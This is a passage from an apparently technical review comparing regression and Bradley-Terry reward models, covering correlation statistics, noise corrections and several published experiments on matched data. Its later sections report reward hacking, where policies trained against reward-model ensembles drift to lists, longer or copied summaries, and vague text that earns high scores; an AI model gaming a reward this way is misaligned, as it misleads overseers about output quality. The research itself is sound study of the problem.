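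Gehrmann gives an example in which language models were prompted to judge whether a news summary was supported by its source article. The models tested matched the human label in 70% to 74% of cases. If their mistakes were independent, two such models would agree about 60% of the time, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 89% of the time. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that they rely on similar features of the text. Noisy labels may explain some of the extra agreement, since the human annotators agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Either way, high agreement between two scorers is weak evidence that they are right.

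### Narrow ranges of quality

A correlation also depends on how much the responses differ. Suppose that each model's score is the response's quality plus an error with a variance of 1, and that the two models' errors are independent. The correlation between their scores is then

variance of quality / (variance of quality + 1)

With a quality variance of 4, the correlation is 0.8. Halving the spread of quality reduces the variance to 1 and the correlation to 0.5, and halving the spread again reduces the correlation to 0.2, even though the models and their errors haven't changed. Two reward models should therefore correlate more strongly on a mixture of responses from weak and strong chatbots than on sixteen responses that one chatbot gives to the same prompt, which is the case best-of-n sampling depends on.

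A slightly different formula applies if a developer selects responses by one model's score and then checks them with another. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the standard correction, known as Thorndike's Case 2, for estimating the full-range correlation from the restricted one. Solving it for the restricted correlation r gives

r = uR / √(1 − R² + u²R²)

where R is the correlation over the full range and u is the standard deviation of the selected scores divided by that of all the scores. If R is 0.8 and selection halves the standard deviation, r is 0.55. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout, and reward models may not have one at the extremes.

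Excluding close pairs has the opposite effect. In the dataset of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, the annotators' agreement on preferences had a weighted kappa of 0.489. Filtering out outlying annotations, disputed pairs and near-ties raised it to 0.878. Some of that increase is automatic, because the researchers selected annotations that agreed. Two reward models would probably also agree more often on the remaining pairs than on the full set.

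### Noise from training

Random error lowers correlations in a predictable way. Psychologists call the correlation between two attempts to measure the same thing by the same method the reliability of the measure. If errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two reward models' scores have a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.52. Even with a perfect true correlation, the observed correlation would be about 0.65.

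Researchers can estimate how reliable a reward model's scores are by training it twice with different random seeds and correlating the two sets of scores. The seed changes the starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples, so the two models may score some responses differently. Scoring the responses twice with the same trained model would miss this noise, because a trained model normally gives the same text the same score each time. To include the variation that comes from which prompts and annotators ended up in the dataset, researchers also need to use a fresh sample of training data, which will usually give a lower correlation.

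Dividing the observed correlation by √(reliability of A × reliability of B) removes the effect of the noise. Spearman (1910) defended this correction against its critics by arguing that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how well someone measured two things as on the things themselves. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, passes on the cautions that the correction doesn't improve the measures and that researchers shouldn't use corrected correlations in significance tests.

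Whether to correct the correlation for noise depends on what it will be used for. A developer choosing between two particular reward models should use the observed 0.52, because the noise in those models will affect every response they rank. The corrected 0.8 is a better measure of whether the two training methods tend to produce the same ranking.

### Traits and methods

Two measures can also disagree because they use different methods, and repeating the measurements does not remove this disagreement. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe every psychological test as a combination of the trait it is meant to measure and the method used to measure it, both of which affect the scores. Differences in scores that come from the method are called method variance. To detect them, Campbell and Fiske measure at least two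 traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table.

For reward models, the traits could be helpfulness and verbosity, which barely correlate in the HelpSteer2 ratings. The contrastive verbosity model would train on pairs in which annotators had picked the wordier response. The table might then look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Regression: helpfulness | Regression: verbosity | Contrastive: helpfulness | Contrastive: verbosity |
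|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression: helpfulness | (0.85) | | | |
| Regression: verbosity | 0.35 | (0.90) | | |
| Contrastive: helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.05 | (0.80) | |
| Contrastive: verbosity | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.85) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities. The two methods correlate at 0.50 on helpfulness and 0.60 on verbosity. Campbell and Fiske want these values to be well above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods, which are 0.05 here. Ideally they should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, 0.35 and 0.25. (A further test, that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern throughout the table, needs at least three traits.)

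Helpfulness and verbosity correlate at 0.35 when regression models score both, but at 0.05 when a regression model scores helpfulness and a contrastive model scores verbosity. Since the reliabilities are similar, the regression models must share something besides the traits, which is the method variance. Someone who saw only the 0.35 correlation might conclude that longer responses are more helpful.

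A study that correlates one regression model with one contrastive model on helpfulness supplies only the 0.50. Campbell and Fiske call this kind of result a fragment and list several possible explanations for a low value. Neither method may measure the trait, only one may, or the trait may not be a single thing. For instance, if a response has a higher mean rating than another but loses most comparisons with it, both models may be accurately measuring different meanings of "helpful". Campbell and Fiske add that the line between trait and method depends on the tester's purpose, so one researcher may study an effect that another treats as a nuisance.

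Their examples from psychology show how large method variance can be. In data from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. The courtesy ratings correlated at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Noise explains part of the difference, because the word-association test had a reliability of only 0.28, compared with 0.82 for the ratings. But correcting for both reliabilities raises the 0.13 correlation to just 0.27.

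### Ratings and rankings in surveys

Survey researchers have compared ratings with rankings, which resemble the two kinds of label used to train reward models. In the 1980 General Social Survey of American adults, some respondents rated the importance of 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty, obedience and curiosity, from 1 to 5. Others ranked the same qualities by choosing the three most desirable and the three least important, then picking the single most desirable and least important. In *The measurement of values in surveys*, Alwin and Krosnick (1985) concluded that the two methods put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole but showed different underlying structures in people's values.

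*The Measurement of Values for Children*, a research report on the same survey, gives a Spearman correlation of 0.966 between the average ratings and average rankings of the 13 qualities by parents in the sample. The rankings suggested a single scale from conformity (obedience and good manners) to independence (curiosity and good judgement). In the ratings, these were two separate factors with a correlation of 0.678, so parents who valued independence highly also tended to value conformity highly.

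The report attributes this to people using different parts of a rating scale. A parent who calls nearly everything "extremely important" raises all 13 ratings, which creates positive correlations among them. This parent-level offset resembles a prompt offset, and subtracting each parent's mean rating removes it. Rankings distort the correlations downward, because placing one quality higher forces others lower.

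It is also unclear whether ranking or rating is the better method. Education, income and other background characteristics explained 44% of the variation in the scale derived from rankings and 27% in the one derived from ratings. This favours rankings if those characteristics shape parents' values. But *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values* (Maio, Roese and colleagues, 1996) presented evidence that ratings are more valid.

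The survey experiment cannot show how closely one person's ratings match the same person's rankings, because each respondent used only one format. Earlier studies cited in the report found that ratings and rankings matched much less closely for individuals than for group averages, mainly because people can give several qualities the same rating. The survey also changed the question people answered, so it is better evidence about the effects of collecting ratings or comparisons than about the effects of the loss function.

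### A design that isolates the objective

Two publicly released reward models usually differ in much more than their objective. They may have different base models and training data, and each was trained with its own random seed. To separate these effects, researchers could train a reward model for every combination of objective, base model, dataset and seed. With two options for each, this would require 16 models. All of them would then score the same new responses, with many responses to each prompt.

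After converting each model's scores to have a mean of zero and a variance of one within every prompt, the researchers could split the variance by source. Suppose that 60% comes from differences between responses that all the models detect, 5% from the objective, 15% from the base model, 10% from the training data, and 10% from the seed and other noise. If these effects simply add up, the correlation between two models is the total of the shares they have in common:

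| What differs between the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Seed | 0.90 |
| Objective and seed | 0.85 |
| Base model, data and seed | 0.65 |
| Objective, base model, data and seed | 0.60 |

Without a baseline from models that share an objective, we can't tell how much of a low correlation is due to a difference in objective. Suppose a released regression model and a released contrastive model correlate at 0.60, while two regression models with the same differences in base model, data and seed correlate at 0.65. The difference in objective then lowers the correlation by 0.05.

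The baseline also provides the reliabilities for the noise correction. If regression models that differ only in seed correlate at 0.6, and contrastive ones at 0.7, then a correlation of 0.65 between the two kinds is as high as the noise allows, which leaves no difference for the objective to explain. A correlation of 0.52 would be 0.8 after correction, which would be evidence of a real difference.

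The effect of the training objective may depend on the base model. It might be large for a small base model and almost absent for a large one, so researchers should compare the objectives within each base model before averaging. Two base models are also too few to estimate how much base models vary in general.

Another difficulty is that each objective normally has its own kind of label. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should train regression models on ratings and contrastive models on direct comparisons. This is a sensible way to test which complete method works better, but it changes both the labels and the loss. Adding a contrastive model trained on pairs derived from the ratings would help separate their effects. Its scores would differ from the regression model's mainly because of the loss, and from those of the model trained on direct comparisons mainly because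 of the labels. The separation is imperfect because turning ratings into pairs loses information.

Researchers should tune the training settings separately for each objective and give both the same number of attempts. The best learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, was 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the helpfulness regression model of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for their plain Bradley-Terry model, so using one rate for both could put one of them at a disadvantage.

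## Experiments that compare the two objectives on the same data

In 2024, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA ran what they describe as the first head-to-head comparison of regression and contrastive reward models on matched data. Both kinds of model had to learn from the same prompts and responses, with labels collected in the format each kind needs. The labels also had to be accurate enough to reveal a difference between the methods, and the labels in several older public datasets are not. Llama-3-70B models trained on those datasets scored at most 60% on the part of RewardBench that compares good responses with great ones, where guessing gives 50%. The same model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings scored above 80%.

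HelpSteer2 meets all the conditions because its annotators both rated and compared the two responses to each prompt.

### Near parity at 70 billion parameters

Every model in the comparison started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the researchers tried the same three learning rates for each. They tested the models on RewardBench, whose overall score is the average accuracy in four categories. Chat pairs a good answer with a bad one, and Chat-Hard pairs a great answer with a good one. Safety pairs a refusal of an unsafe request with a response that complies, and Reasoning pairs a correct answer to a math or coding problem with an incorrect one.

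| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
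| Scaled Bradley-Terry, started from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |

The best pure regression model and the best pure contrastive model differ by 0.3 points. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the label format and the training method matter little, as long as training uses all the information in the labels. For comparisons, this information includes how strongly annotators preferred the winner.

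The margin loss uses this information too, but it scores no better than the plain loss. The researchers say this is because it penalises correct predictions too heavily. Suppose annotators called one response "much better" and the model scores it 1 point higher than the other. The margin loss is then 2.13, even though the order is right, while the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores the better response 3 points lower, the margin loss is 6.0 and the scaled loss is 9.1. Scaling therefore focuses training on pairs that the model puts in the wrong order.

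Another possible reason the scaled version comes so close to regression is that multiplying the loss by the strength of preference moves its minimum towards the order of the mean ratings, which is also the target of squared error. In every category, the scaled model is within 1.4 points of the helpfulness regression model, while the plain Bradley-Terry model differs from the regression model by up to 4.1. This fits the theory, but with one result for each method it could be a coincidence.

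A gap of 0.3 points is too small to interpret. If two models order 10% of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs differently, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of test pairs alone. The plain Bradley-Terry model's deficit of 1.5 points is more likely to be real, though retraining with another seed could shrink it.

All the scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used RewardBench to choose between versions of each model. They tested up to four saved versions from a training run and reported the best score. For the five-attribute regression model, they also used the benchmark to choose the attribute weights, trying 21 values for each attribute, or about four million combinations. That model still scored lower than the one trained on helpfulness alone. Choosing the best version on the test set raises scores most for methods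 whose results vary most between versions, so an unstable method can look as good as a stable one.

### Separating the labels from the loss

The two kinds of model trained on different amounts of data from the same pool of responses. The regression models trained on about 20,000 rated responses for two passes. The contrastive models trained on 6,766 pairs for only one pass, because a second made them overfit. Regression training therefore processed about three times as many responses and took three times as much computing time.

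The contrastive models also never trained on ties or on the most disputed pairs. Excluding disputed pairs seems to matter about as much as the choice of loss. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues included those pairs, the score of their model that started from a regression model fell from 93.7 to 92.7. It fell to 92.3 when they also averaged all the annotations for each pair instead of only the three closest. They did not test including the ties.

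When comparing responses, annotators had to put following the prompt's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two responses were tied on all of these, they had to prefer the shorter one. The ratings from 0 to 4 needed no tie-break because annotators could give both responses the same number. Some preferences between equally rated responses may therefore reflect the length rule rather than a finer judgement of quality, and a contrastive model could learn from them to favour short answers in close cases.

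The two kinds of label still agree closely overall, with a correlation of 0.90, and some of the remaining disagreement is annotator noise that training should average out. The labels therefore give little reason to expect a weak correlation between the two kinds of model on responses like those in HelpSteer2.

One experiment comes close to changing the loss without changing the labels. The researchers converted the HelpSteer2 ratings into pairs and continued training the helpfulness regression model on them with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. The overall RewardBench score went from 93.0 to 92.9, and the scores for Chat, Chat-Hard and Safety did not change. The same procedure with direct comparisons raised the overall score to 93.7, so the improvement seems to come from the new labels rather than the new loss. However, the researchers selected the version that scored best on RewardBench, so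 if training on the converted pairs had made the model steadily worse, they would have selected one that had barely changed.

Another experiment changed the labels but kept the same loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using a loss derived from Bradley-Terry. The researchers used DPO to train one model on direct comparisons and another on pairs derived from the ratings. They evaluated both on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed GPT-4 model, adjusted for length. The model trained on direct comparisons scored 40.4% and the other scored 32.6%, a difference of more than three standard errors. So the source of the labels can matter a lot even when the loss stays contrastive.

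### How far the rankings could differ

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues give accuracies but no correlation between the scores of their regression and contrastive models. The accuracies do set limits on how often the two can disagree about RewardBench pairs. Averaging the limits over the four categories gives the following ranges:

| Compared with regression on helpfulness | Pairs ordered differently | Kendall's tau |
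|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 2.6% to 15.5% | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 0.7% to 14.4% | 0.71 to 0.99 |

The scaled Bradley-Terry model and the regression model each order about 93% of this benchmark's pairs correctly, so they must agree on most pairs, and the correlation within pairs cannot be weak. They could disagree on anywhere from almost no pairs, if they make nearly the same mistakes, to about one pair in seven, if their mistakes are entirely different.

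The limits are much looser on harder pairs. On Chat-Hard, the same two models could disagree on anywhere from 0.7% to 32.3% of pairs, or a tau between 0.35 and 0.99. Best-of-n sampling usually involves pairs more like these, and often ones even closer in quality, because all the responses come from the same language model.

### Score scales after training

The two objectives produce scores on very different scales. The regression models' outputs usually stay between 0 and 4, where 0 means "not helpful", 3 means "mostly helpful" and 4 means "perfectly helpful". The best contrastive model scored RewardBench responses from −33.5 to 2.7.

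That contrastive model started as a regression model with outputs on a 0 to 4 scale, but contrastive training did not constrain its outputs to that range. The researchers then applied ExPO, which extends the change in a network's weights during training further in the same direction. They searched for the best size of extension, and the RewardBench score rose from 93.7 to 94.1. ExPO probably also spread the model's outputs over a wider range.

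Appendix G of *HelpSteer2-Preference* shows that a response with a score of −15 is as likely to be the chosen response as the rejected one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that a score cannot indicate whether a response is good without the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The conclusion is right, but the even split is weak evidence for it. A perfectly calibrated rating could also have a score at which responses are chosen as often as they are rejected, since a response rated 3 beats one rated 2 and loses to one rated 4. The stronger reason is that −15 has no fixed meaning, because prompt offsets could make it the score of an excellent answer to one prompt and of a useless answer to another.

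They therefore recommend regression models for filtering training data by an absolute threshold, and contrastive models only for choosing among responses to the same prompt. The contrastive scores span about 36 points. If much of that spread comes from offsets that vary by prompt, a correlation between the two kinds of model computed across all prompts would mostly reflect those offsets.

The difference in scale also affects which objective to train on first. A regression model started from the scaled Bradley-Terry model scored 92.2, compared with 93.0 for one trained directly from the language model. The researchers attribute the lower score to the starting point. If a network's first predictions are around −30 and the targets lie between 0 and 4, the initial squared errors are very large, and the first training steps may damage what the network has already learned.

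### Smaller base models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, repeated the comparison with 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained each one by regression on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and, separately, with the plain Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models, by an average of 13 points over the whole set. Grouping their results by size, and adding the corresponding models of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, gives these average scores:

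| Size of base model | Number of base models | Regression | Plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 |
| 3 to 6 billion | 7 | 77.6 | 60.7 |
| 6 to 10.3 billion | 21 | 80.4 | 64.1 |
| 70 billion | 1 | 92.4 | 91.5 |

Ahrabian and colleagues' results do not support their claim that the gap between regression and Bradley-Terry is much smaller for stronger base models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, or their suggestion that it could therefore close at 70 billion parameters. The gaps for those two models are 10.4 and 15.8 points, close to the average or above it. The largest gap, 28.2 points, is for Falcon3-10B, the biggest model in the study and one of the strongest when trained by regression. Up to 10 billion parameters, regression improves with model size while Bradley-Terry barely does.

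A more likely explanation is that many of the contrastive training runs went badly. Chat is the easiest category, and nearly all the regression models scored 89% or more there. The contrastive version of Falcon3-10B scored 53.1%, barely better than guessing, and that of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 scored 56.7%. The regression versions of the same two models scored about 95%, so language models of this size can distinguish good answers from bad ones. Ahrabian and colleagues also noticed much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss.

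The contrastive training was also very short. One pass through 6,766 pairs in batches of 64 takes about 106 steps, compared with about 600 for the regression training, and the learning rate was warming up for the first 20. A 70-billion-parameter model may need fewer steps because its hidden states probably already separate good responses from bad ones more clearly, but neither study tested this.

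The studies also chose between saved versions of a model differently. Ahrabian and colleagues picked each contrastive model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. This is fairer than picking it by its benchmark score, but HelpSteer2 has only 352 such pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of more than 2 percentage points. With ten learning rates and several saved versions for each, the version with the highest accuracy could easily have come first by chance. Selecting on RewardBench itself would have excluded versions that did badly there, which may have helped the contrastive models at 70 billion parameters.

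Results from other researchers show how much depends on such details. Zhang and colleagues trained a contrastive model from Gemma-2B-it, one of the 40 base models, on 40,000 pairs from another dataset. It scored 94.7% on Chat, compared with 79.6% for the version trained on the HelpSteer2 comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry loss can work well there even in a small model. Their regression models did worse than those of Ahrabian and colleagues, despite the same base models and the same HelpSteer2 ratings:

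| Base model | Regression in Zhang and colleagues | Regression in Ahrabian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it | 55.8 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 66.0 | 77.6 |

One probable cause is how the five outputs are combined into a single score. Ahrabian and colleagues chose the weights that best reproduced the held-out comparisons. Zhang and colleagues took a simple mean in their joint model, described below, and if they did the same here, verbosity counted as much as helpfulness. The differences of 9 and 12 points between the two sets of regression models are nearly as large as the average gap between regression and Bradley-Terry. Choosing weights to match comparisons also means that the stronger regression models were not trained on ratings alone.

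Among the small models, the two versions of Falcon3-10B differ so much in accuracy that they must order at least 28% of RewardBench pairs differently, so Kendall's tau can be at most 0.44. The simpler explanation for this fairly weak agreement is that one version learned very little, but someone who looked only at the correlation between their scores might conclude that regression and contrastive models measure different things.

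### Simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with their classifier, which predicts from a single response whether it won its comparison. Both methods learn from the same wins and losses, so the experiment does not test regression on ratings, but it is a cleaner test of the loss function.

Six language models generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The researchers turned each prompt and its response into a fixed vector and trained only a lightweight model on those vectors. The Bradley-Terry model was a small neural network, and the classifier was either a small neural network or LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. Instead of human annotators, the researchers used an existing "gold" reward model and added random errors. The probability of a correct label was σ(β × the difference in gold scores), so a larger β meant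 more reliable labels. They tested each trained reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 responses to each new prompt and measuring how much the gold score improved.

The classifier generally did better. With 40,000 comparisons, its advantage grew as the labels became noisier, up to an error rate of 38%. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifier also did better with any number of comparisons from 5,000 to 40,000, but the researchers ran that test at β = 1, the third-noisiest of their six settings.

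It is unclear how far this carries over to real reward models. In Liu and colleagues' Skywork experiments, a similar classifier did not beat plain Bradley-Terry when the whole network was trained. The simulation also gives all annotators the same gold score, so the mean and the majority favour the same response, which removes the main theoretical reason for the rankings to differ. Any difference between the methods in the simulation must come from how they handle noise and limited data.

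Equal improvements from best-of-500 sampling also would not show that two reward models rank responses alike. The models could pick different responses with the same gold score, or pick the same response and rank the other 499 differently.

Under both losses, comparing responses to different prompts generally gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. To find out why, Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt with the gold model and built training pairs from the two with the middle scores. With responses this close in score, same-prompt comparisons often produced reward models that were little use for picking better answers, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, comparisons across prompts made much less difference.

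### Training on both objectives at once

NVIDIA trained its best model on ratings first, then on comparisons. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on both at the same time, with two linear heads that take the same hidden states as input. One head produces a contrastive score and the other predicts attribute ratings. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on a set of pairs plus the squared error on a set of ratings, and the two sets can contain different prompts.

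With Gemma-2B-it as the base model, 40,000 pairs from a collection called Unified-Feedback and the HelpSteer2 ratings, both heads did better on RewardBench than models trained on one objective:

| | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive score | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Mean of the regression outputs | 55.8 | 65.4 |

The regression head improved even more with Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 66.0 to 79.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the objectives are complementary. They suggest that training on ratings helps the network make finer distinctions in quality, while training on comparisons helps it place responses correctly when ratings are scarce.

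The extra data could explain much of this, because the jointly trained network was trained on both datasets and each separate model on only one. A fairer control would convert the HelpSteer2 ratings into pairs and add them to the contrastive model's training data. The same problem affects the comparison between the paper's 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 89.0, and a 70-billion-parameter regression model from NVIDIA, which scored 88.8. The larger model was trained only on HelpSteer2, while the smaller one also used 40,000 pairs, both in its main training and in learning how to weight the attributes for each prompt.

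They also tried averaging the scores of separate contrastive and regression models. The average was worse than the contrastive model alone at choosing the best of up to 405 responses to prompts unlike those in the training data. So the two models must have ranked some responses differently, and including the weaker regression model's scores led to worse choices.

In the joint network, averaging the two heads' scores gave about the same results as using the contrastive head alone. The two heads may have ranked responses similarly. Alternatively, the contrastive scores, which have no fixed range, may have varied much more than the predicted ratings and so almost entirely determined the average.

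The two heads of the Gemma-2B-it network above must have ordered at least 11% of the Reasoning pairs differently, because the contrastive head was right on 62.7% of them and the regression head on 51.4%. Averaged over the four categories, this minimum is nearly 6%. The average is almost 11% in a second network, trained on 400,000 pairs and on ratings by GPT-4.

Both heads belong to the same network, so the base model and the random seed cannot explain this disagreement. The different losses could explain it, but so could the different training data. Another possible explanation is that the regression score averages several attributes, some of which may have little to do with which response people prefer.

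## Disagreement between reward models trained with the same objective

The disagreement between reward models trained with the same objective provides a baseline for judging how much the objective matters. Several experiments provide part of this baseline by repeating training with the same loss but different seeds or base models.

### Ten heads on one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, compared ten reward models built from Gemma-2B-it. They describe the models as independently trained, but the procedure in their appendix takes less compute than training ten models separately. They first trained the whole network with a single head on about 50,000 preference pairs, stopping when the loss reached 0.3. They then added nine heads, froze everything else, and trained all ten heads together for another half pass through the data. Each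 head has 2,048 weights, so the second stage adjusted 20,480 of the network's 2.5 billion weights.

Each of the ten heads scored the preferred responses in RewardBench. The variance of the ten scores for a response ranged from about 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 in each category, so the scores for a typical response had a standard deviation of at least 2 points.

Offsets could produce that much variance without changing the order of any responses. To rule this out, Banerjee and colleagues also calculated the variance of the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, in which offsets cancel. They plot it, call it substantial, and conclude that the heads learned different preferences. But heads that differ only in scale would also produce different gaps. If one head scores the preferred response 2 points higher and another scores it 4 points higher, the gaps have a variance of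 2, even though both heads prefer the same response. Banerjee and colleagues don't report correlations between the heads or the share of pairs that they order differently, so we can't tell from the paper how far their rankings differ.

The noise variance is also hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between responses. A noise variance of 4 gives a reliability of 36/40, or 0.9, if the variance between responses is 36, but only 4/8, or 0.5, if the variance between responses is 4.

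The ten heads probably vary less than ten separate networks would, because they share most of their training. All ten use the same hidden states, so if the first stage didn't encode a difference between two responses, no head can use it. Separate networks could each have failed to encode different things. The heads also trained on the same batches in the same order, which removes another source of randomness.

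Freezing the network may exaggerate the variation in a different way. With fixed hidden states, training a head with the Bradley-Terry loss is logistic regression on h(chosen) − h(rejected). That problem has no separate local minima, so ten heads trained to completion should produce nearly identical score gaps. The second stage lasted only 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. AdamW, the usual optimiser, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so few weights could have moved by much more than 0.02. New heads often start with random weights of about that size. Some of the measured spread may therefore come from the starting weights, and longer training would have removed it.

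### Seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning

In an earlier experiment, *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained every network in full. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, the researchers then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

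Two of the tasks used preference pairs. In TL;DR, people had compared summaries of Reddit posts, and in the other they had compared replies from an assistant for helpfulness. For these tasks the researchers added a term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + η(r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

Here η is a small positive number. The extra term pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, so the scores for a prompt can no longer shift by an arbitrary offset. The models for the third task, judging whether a summary is consistent with its source, learned from labels on single examples, which don't allow such an offset.

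The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data (mean and standard deviation, in percent):

| Parameters | TL;DR | Helpfulness | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |

Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different ones more than half the time, on both preference tasks and at all three model sizes.

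This result is compatible with a fairly high correlation between the models' scores, because picking the same winner out of 16 responses is a demanding test. Two models that chose at random would differ 94% of the time. If two models' scores follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8 within each prompt, the models still choose different responses slightly more than half the time.

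The pretraining seed affected disagreement more than the fine-tuning seed did. When one reward model was used to select a response, other models from the same pretraining run scored it nearly as high, while models from other pretraining runs scored it significantly lower. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to underspecification. Many scoring rules fit the preference data about equally well, and pretraining influences which one the model learns.

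Reward models also agreed less as a language model was trained against one of them. At intervals during reinforcement learning on TL;DR, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt and calculated the Spearman correlation between pairs of reward models. The correlation declined during training, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting language model was weak. It was also substantially lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds. A baseline for agreement measured on ordinary responses will therefore be too high for responses from a language model trained against a reward model.

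Overall accuracy can also be fairly stable across training runs while accuracy in one category varies much more. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a paper on generating preference data, reports results from repeating reward model training with five seeds and testing on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The overall score had a spread of about 0.011, but the spread was 0.072 in a category that tests subtle differences in preference. These are probably standard deviations on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make them 1.1 and 7.2 percentage points.

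Some evidence also suggests that separate heads are a poor substitute for separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model that is harder to exploit, cites a comparison of two kinds of ensemble that need little compute. Giving each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights spread through the network, was more effective against reward hacking than giving each member its own linear head. In reward hacking, a language model earns high scores by exploiting a reward model's mistakes.

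### Mistakes that every seed shares

If models with different seeds made unrelated mistakes, averaging their scores would cancel most of the mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models, each with 3 billion parameters. Single models and ensembles chose among TL;DR summaries, and a larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original language model. Summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds.

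Averaging did not remove the mistakes that all the models made. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble trained on helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. After training against the TL;DR ensemble, summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. The models trained on single labels also all rewarded short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source.

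The larger reward model that acted as judge was trained on the same preference data, so it could have made the same mistakes. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on that data, to compare the responses. PaLM 2 ranked the ensembles in much the same way but detected more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. A high baseline correlation between reward models with the same objective and data therefore partly reflects shared mistakes.

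### Values inherited from the base model

Most developers build a reward model from an existing language model, and that choice affects the reward model's value biases as well as its accuracy. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten released reward models to score single-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Six of the models were based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma.

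The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "skills", while communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". For each model and question, the researchers ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each group. Because they ranked the words separately for each question, prompt offsets and the scale of the scores could not affect the result.

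The question had 54 versions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal is evidence that the models weren't simply giving certain words high scores regardless of the question.

The averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If both groups were normally distributed, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily. The difference is easier to see among the highest-scoring words. On average, the top ten for a Gemma-based model contained five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for a Llama-based model contained 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency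 words.

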